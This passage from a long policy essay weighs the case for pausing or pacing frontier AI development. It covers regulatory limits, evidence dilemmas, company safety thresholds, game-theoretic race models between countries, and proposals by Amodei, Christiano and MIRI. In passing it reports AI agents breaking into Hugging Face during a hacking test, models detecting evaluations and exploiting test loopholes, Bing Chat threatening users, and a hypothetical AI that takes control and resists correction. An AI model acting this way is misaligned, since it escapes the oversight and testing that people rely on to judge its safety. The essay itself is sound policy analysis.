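Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better result in the worst case. In that case the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. Since it likes risk more than society does, society would also want to avoid any danger that makes the company hold back. They also show that, among rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have a reason to abandon later, which matters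 because companies often expect governments to give in.

A limit of this kind suits the hypothetical system in the table. Suppose waiting teaches people nothing, but a year of use by a tenth of the intended users reveals whether the system is good. Even if those users could never stop using it, the trial would be worth about 51 units (0.6 × 91 − 0.4 × 10), compared with 20 for deploying the system to everyone.

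Even with the proof, the regulator has the difficult practical work of deciding how much society values the gains and fears the harm, estimating the chance that the technology is dangerous, and measuring how far a company has scaled it up. It will set a useless limit if it is far too optimistic and stop everything if it is far too pessimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them are questions for democratic debate.

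In March 2023 many public figures signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that with hindsight the letter seemed premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The agents broke into Hugging Face a month later. The break-in weakens the claim about harm and suggests that such judgements can quickly become outdated. But it doesn't vindicate the letter, since a six-month pause in 2023 is very unlikely to have prevented an incident in 2026.

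### Two dilemmas about evidence

The philosopher David Collingridge described a similar difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923, and by the time the damage to children's brains was clear, engines and refineries all over the world relied on lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

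Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. People may suffer serious harm if governments wait for conclusive data, but governments that act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions". Collingridge worried that a bad technology would become entrenched, and a bad rule could too. He advised preferring choices that people can correct later, which helps guard against both dangers.

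The right response to the dilemma depends on where evidence comes from. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophic risks. He said regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

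Casper and colleagues think a standard like this can prevent people from getting the evidence it requires. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because a court might see the documents. Experience is also a poor guide to unprecedented events. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

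Casper and colleagues add that industries have delayed rules before by demanding more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A similar argument about climate science followed in 1990. These cases show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but they were chosen from cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A list of feared dangers that never materialised would make the same demand look wise.

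Their remedy does not depend on these comparisons. They list 15 measures that would produce information, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. A lack of information is a reason to adopt these measures sooner, though it may be a reason to delay a ban. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one.

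Companies object that such requirements are burdensome and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if the information leads lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. This is convincing for large companies, but a small developer may find independent assessments much harder to afford, so it matters which models the requirements cover.

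### Resilience or restricted access?

Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures, including incident reports, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, but they oppose restricting access to powerful AI. They think estimates of the danger are too unreliable to justify restrictions, and that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that others can reasonably reject.

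They would rather build resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological attacks, for example, governments could track dangerous materials, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders, which would also stop a terrorist who had never used AI. Against hackers, hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own weaknesses first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call these measures "no regret" policies because they help whatever AI turns out to be like.

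Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. For years, free software has found certain flaws in programs far faster than any person can. Attackers could use it too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the early years teenagers could bring down major websites. They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation relies on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

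A few months can still help if defenders use them well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A more serious problem for resilience is that a society can recover only from harm that leaves it able to act. Resilience helps with an attack on a hospital's computers or an outbreak that doctors can contain, but it helps much less against an AI that takes control and stops people from correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two approaches conflict here, because making powerful models widely available would help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

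Resilience also needs funding. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments' record was underwhelming, and that the American federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. So demands for stronger evidence can't be the only cause of delay. Restrictions on a few companies are tempting partly because they require less of the government. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that self-interest might lead governments to do more, since countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could end up ahead of those that rushed.

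The no-regret measures would be worth having on almost any view of AI. People disagree about what to do with a model that might be too dangerous to release before those measures are in place. Holding the model back for some months is easy to reverse, unlike publishing its weights. The value of keeping options open therefore favours a delay when the possible harm is large and defenders will use the time, but it gives little support to a permanent licensing system.

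### Commitments that wait for a measurement

Many AI companies have tried to avoid acting either too early or too late by deciding in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model without specific safeguards if tests show it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The promise places little burden on the company until a model reaches that level, and when one does, the company already has a plan to work from. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

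Some of these commitments have had an effect. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. The companies took this precaution without proof of danger, and they could still sell their products.

The approach depends on tests that work, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often detect when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. In the invented example, suppose the year of waiting is used for a test that every good system passes and 80% of harmful ones fail. Waiting is then worth about 47 units (0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 90). If harmful systems learn to pass every time, waiting is worth 18 units, less than deploying the system without a test.

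The commitments faced a harder case on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to cross the highest threshold for hacking ability in its safety plan, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and began to release a more limited version two days later. The threshold led to restrictions, but OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, had also set the threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

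Anthropic had gone further than most companies by promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So far, companies have been more willing to add safeguards to products they can still sell than to keep a promise to stop development.

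A threshold that applies only at release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, the kind of test these plans rely on. Companies would need to commit to strong isolation before such a test begins, when they don't yet know what the model can do.

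## What does acting now mean when companies and states compete?

Most strong measures are risky to take alone, because a company or country that stops may only lose its place to a rival that carries on. Anthropic, for example, refuses to promise a pause unless it is well ahead. But "acting now" can mean anything from hiring a few more researchers to outlawing superintelligence, and some of these steps don't depend on what rivals do.

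### From research to a ban

The table lists five kinds of measure, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Measure | What people lose if the danger is small or distant | What they gain if it is real | How easily they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Money and researchers' time | A better chance of controlling the system, whoever builds it | Easily, by ending the funding |
| Disclosure and outside audits | Staff time, some trade secrets, and a burden on small companies | Earlier warning, and evidence for or against stricter measures | Easily, though nobody can take back published information |
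| Building the ability to pause | Spending on security, slower research, and some government monitoring of chips | A later pause that holds | Fairly easily, if governments give up their new powers |
| Coordinated pacing | Months or years of AI's benefits, and perhaps a lead over countries that don't join | Time for safety research to catch up | The rule can have an end date, but people who died waiting can't benefit |
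| A ban on superintelligence | The largest benefits, possibly for decades | No danger from superintelligence while the ban holds | With difficulty, because governments have to agree to end it |

Building the ability to pause is the least familiar of these measures. It includes better protection of model weights, because a developer that stops work on a dangerous model gains little if thieves copy it and continue. It also includes tracking the most advanced chips and deciding in advance who may order a halt.

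Pacing and a ban also depend on less demanding measures, such as research and audits, because researchers have to use the time well, and without audits nobody can tell when to end a pause.

### Why companies rarely slow down alone

A delay can be good for humanity but bad for the company that delays. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $5 billion and lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives on average, worth $8 billion even at $1 million a life. But if the company has 10,000 employees, their share of that benefit is worth about $10,000.

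Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how competition makes it hard for a company to slow down. Every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In the summer of 2026 it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. But outside testers then found that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that they were testing it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

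If a rival's AI can do all the work of AI research, a company that pauses for a month may fall several months behind. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less careful people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. There is some evidence for this. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow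 the pace’* (2026). But giving evaluators access is a small sacrifice. A company is much less likely to give up months of progress to impress job applicants.

### A race between two countries

The same problem arises between states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a simple game to examine when a country would hold back out of self-interest.

Two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country that pauses takes the time to make its system safe and may still win. If a country that raced wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a disaster for both countries. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the other country, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control does damage C.

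Suppose that the countries are evenly matched and that the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. In one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues examine, a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Its expected value is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C),

compared with 0.5 if it pauses too. The next table gives one country's expected value for each pair of choices.

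| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. People usually have this situation in mind when they say a pause is impossible.

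When C is 5, each country does best by copying the other. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. When C is 10, a country does best by pausing even if its rival races. By the paper's formulas, pausing is in a country's own interest once C reaches about 1.6 if its rival also pauses, and once C reaches about 8.9 if its rival races.

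If racing always gives the same advantage in speed, the condition for mutual restraint between equals is roughly

C > 0.39 × W ÷ r − 1,

where r is the chance that a winner who raced loses control. A C of 1.6 is not a high bar. It means that a loss of control is 1.6 times as far below coming second as a safe win is above it, and most people would surely put extinction much lower than that. But if a government thinks r is 2% instead of 15%, C has to be about 18. Two governments that care equally about survival may therefore behave very differently because they disagree about the danger.

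A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If W is 0.5, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 0.3. The economic writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy (Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026)). If he is right, W is lower than talk of a decisive victory implies.

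A lead gives the two sides opposite incentives. Suppose that one country would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader should then pause whatever the other country does, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard should race, because caution would leave it almost no chance of winning. The laggard then wins about a third of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 5%, compared with 15% if both race. The laggard would join a mutual pause only if C were at least 3.7.

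Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the game, a larger American lead makes it safer for America to slow down alone but gives China less reason to agree to a mutual pause.

Roussel and colleagues probably make restraint look somewhat easier than it is, because they assume that a pause removes all the danger. If a pause only cut the danger from 15% to 5%, with the same loss of speed, C would have to reach 2.7 instead of 1.6. They also treat each state as a single player who chooses once, but a president may care more about the next election than the next decade. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

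Some argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control of AI as high. The evidence is mostly expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. It shows that concern has spread, but not that any government would give up a lead in AI because of it.

### Trust, cheating and verification

When each side does best by copying the other, the outcome depends on how much each trusts the other to pause. If C is 2, a country should pause only if it sees at least a 79% chance that its rival will too. If C is 5, a 20% chance is enough. A government that fears a loss of control less (a lower C) therefore needs more proof that its rival is keeping its word.

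Critics expect the other side to cheat. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

Outsiders can't easily verify even a pause by a single company. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale had already mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators with the same access as employees could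 check such claims at American companies, but neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to start a pause without an agreement. A leading company would stop research on more capable AI, move its staff to alignment and products, and invite others to follow. If they didn't, it would start training again. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses.

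In the game, a visible pause of this kind could help when C is 5, because a rival who sees it does best by pausing too. When C is 1, the rival would use the time to get ahead. The plan's main attraction is that, either way, the company risks only the time the trial takes. Irving admits that the plan isn't simple, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

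### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Under the plan described in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), companies would admit evaluators and coordinate on safety standards, which might require the American government to exempt them from competition law. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies elsewhere didn't speed up while American companies slowed down.

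On 30 November, Amodei went into more detail. He still considers a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he asks for laws that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would let officials block a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. His most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model, during which it could not use that model to make the next one more capable. This would give people time to study the model first.

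Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay.

These measures would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. These are middle values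 from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay that hurts one company may hardly change when the world gets dangerous AI.

Their deeper disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down for long enough probably requires an international agreement. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under Gan's assumptions,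 one well-used year would remove most of the danger, which would support Amodei's view, but nobody has tested those assumptions.

Amodei and Lifland also want different limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei would stop a model that reaches a dangerous level without matching safeguards. As Rodriguez notes, a rule like this delays only what it needs to, but it depends on safety tests that models can increasingly recognise. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without judging whether a model is safe, though better methods let a company achieve more with the same chips. A waiting period avoids both problems, but someone has to decide whether a piece of work makes AI safer or more capable, and Anthropic's 14-day rule leaves that decision to Anthropic.

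Others object to the regulator. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts news and opinion, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He complains that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that established companies would write the rules and keep others out. The article also reports that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. Google evidently hadn't stopped after Amodei's September appeal, though these releases came before his November proposals.

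### Slowing down now to be able to brake later

Christiano gives a different reason for slowing down immediately. He thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace, and that developers will probably need to slow down at some point during the transition. He worries that by then they may not be able to.

In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that the leading companies can't protect their models well enough. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal it or the methods for building it. The company would then be racing against the thief and could no longer slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better AI methods until they can protect their models and research secrets.

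Security work done now can make a later pause much more effective. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 25%, but would have no effect if someone stole the model. With a 50% chance of theft, the pause lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points on average. If a few months of security work now cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the same pause lowers the risk by 22.5 points, nearly twice as much.

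The argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to know when the dangerous moment will come. It also addresses the objection that any delay should be saved for later, since a saved delay is useless if nobody can use it. Its weakness is the condition for ending the pause. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), protecting a model from a foreign state seems impossible once it runs on the big cloud companies' machines around the world, and would still be very hard if the model stayed inside the company. If companies had to wait for perfect security, the pause would never end. A workable version needs a lower standard, such as making theft take longer than the pause is likely to last.

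### A draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI have written the most detailed proposal for stopping altogether, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

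The treaty would forbid training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, its early 2025 model. People could keep using existing models.

To catch cheats, the coalition would track every advanced chip from the factory and inspect the places that use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two to five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat would need many secret sites or much better methods.

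Better AI methods are the hardest part to control, so the treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors can't detect a new idea by its electricity use, as they can a data centre, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. These sources might reveal a large programme, but would probably miss a few talented people who kept quiet.

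The concentration of chips makes the plan more realistic than it sounds. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, so two governments could control most of it. The article also cites a precedent from November 2024, when both countries agreed that AI should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much to make that promise, though, so it is weak evidence that they would agree to give up more.

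Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end America's lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They consider accepting all this better than even a 10% chance of extinction. They also say that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. The coalition would therefore put pressure on countries that refused to join, and would disrupt their projects if necessary. That could start the kind of conflict the treaty is meant to prevent. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

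### Would a pause ever end?

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), gives an economic reason to share Bostrom's worry that a pause could last too long. It argues that AI advances quickly because investors expect it to, and that if a pause scared them away, progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips and restarting would be difficult. In wolajacy's view, never having superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

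Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this worry is greatly exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it.

There is some historical evidence both that investment in AI would recover after a pause and that a pause could become permanent. Funding for AI recovered from both of its earlier collapses once the technology improved. But American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although no federal law banned them. Nuclear power competed with coal and gas, whereas human-level AI has no comparable alternative, so investors would have a stronger reason to return to it. A pause of a few months is also much less likely to deter them than a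 treaty that might last for decades. The risk of a permanent stop is therefore a good reason to set an end date for a pause, but a much weaker reason to reject pausing altogether.

### What governments have done

The American government has refused to slow down. In September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). That week, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord belongs with disclosure and audits on the scale from research to a ban. It doesn't limit how fast companies may advance, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

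Mallaby describes American policy as an attempt to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, and he thinks these aims conflict. The accord fits that description because it offers the public some reassurance without asking companies to slow down.

The White House has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could make both governments safer without either giving up a lead, which may be why they agreed to it. It could also help them build trust, but neither could use it to verify that the other isn't training a dangerous model in secret.

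Some members of Congress want far more. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a government department for AI, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Unless Trump changed his mind, the bill would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

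European leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November and invited Hinton to speak about its dangers. But Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that they came mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and that the EU has promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI. If Europe succeeds, the race will have a third serious competitor, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a stable pause harder to reach.
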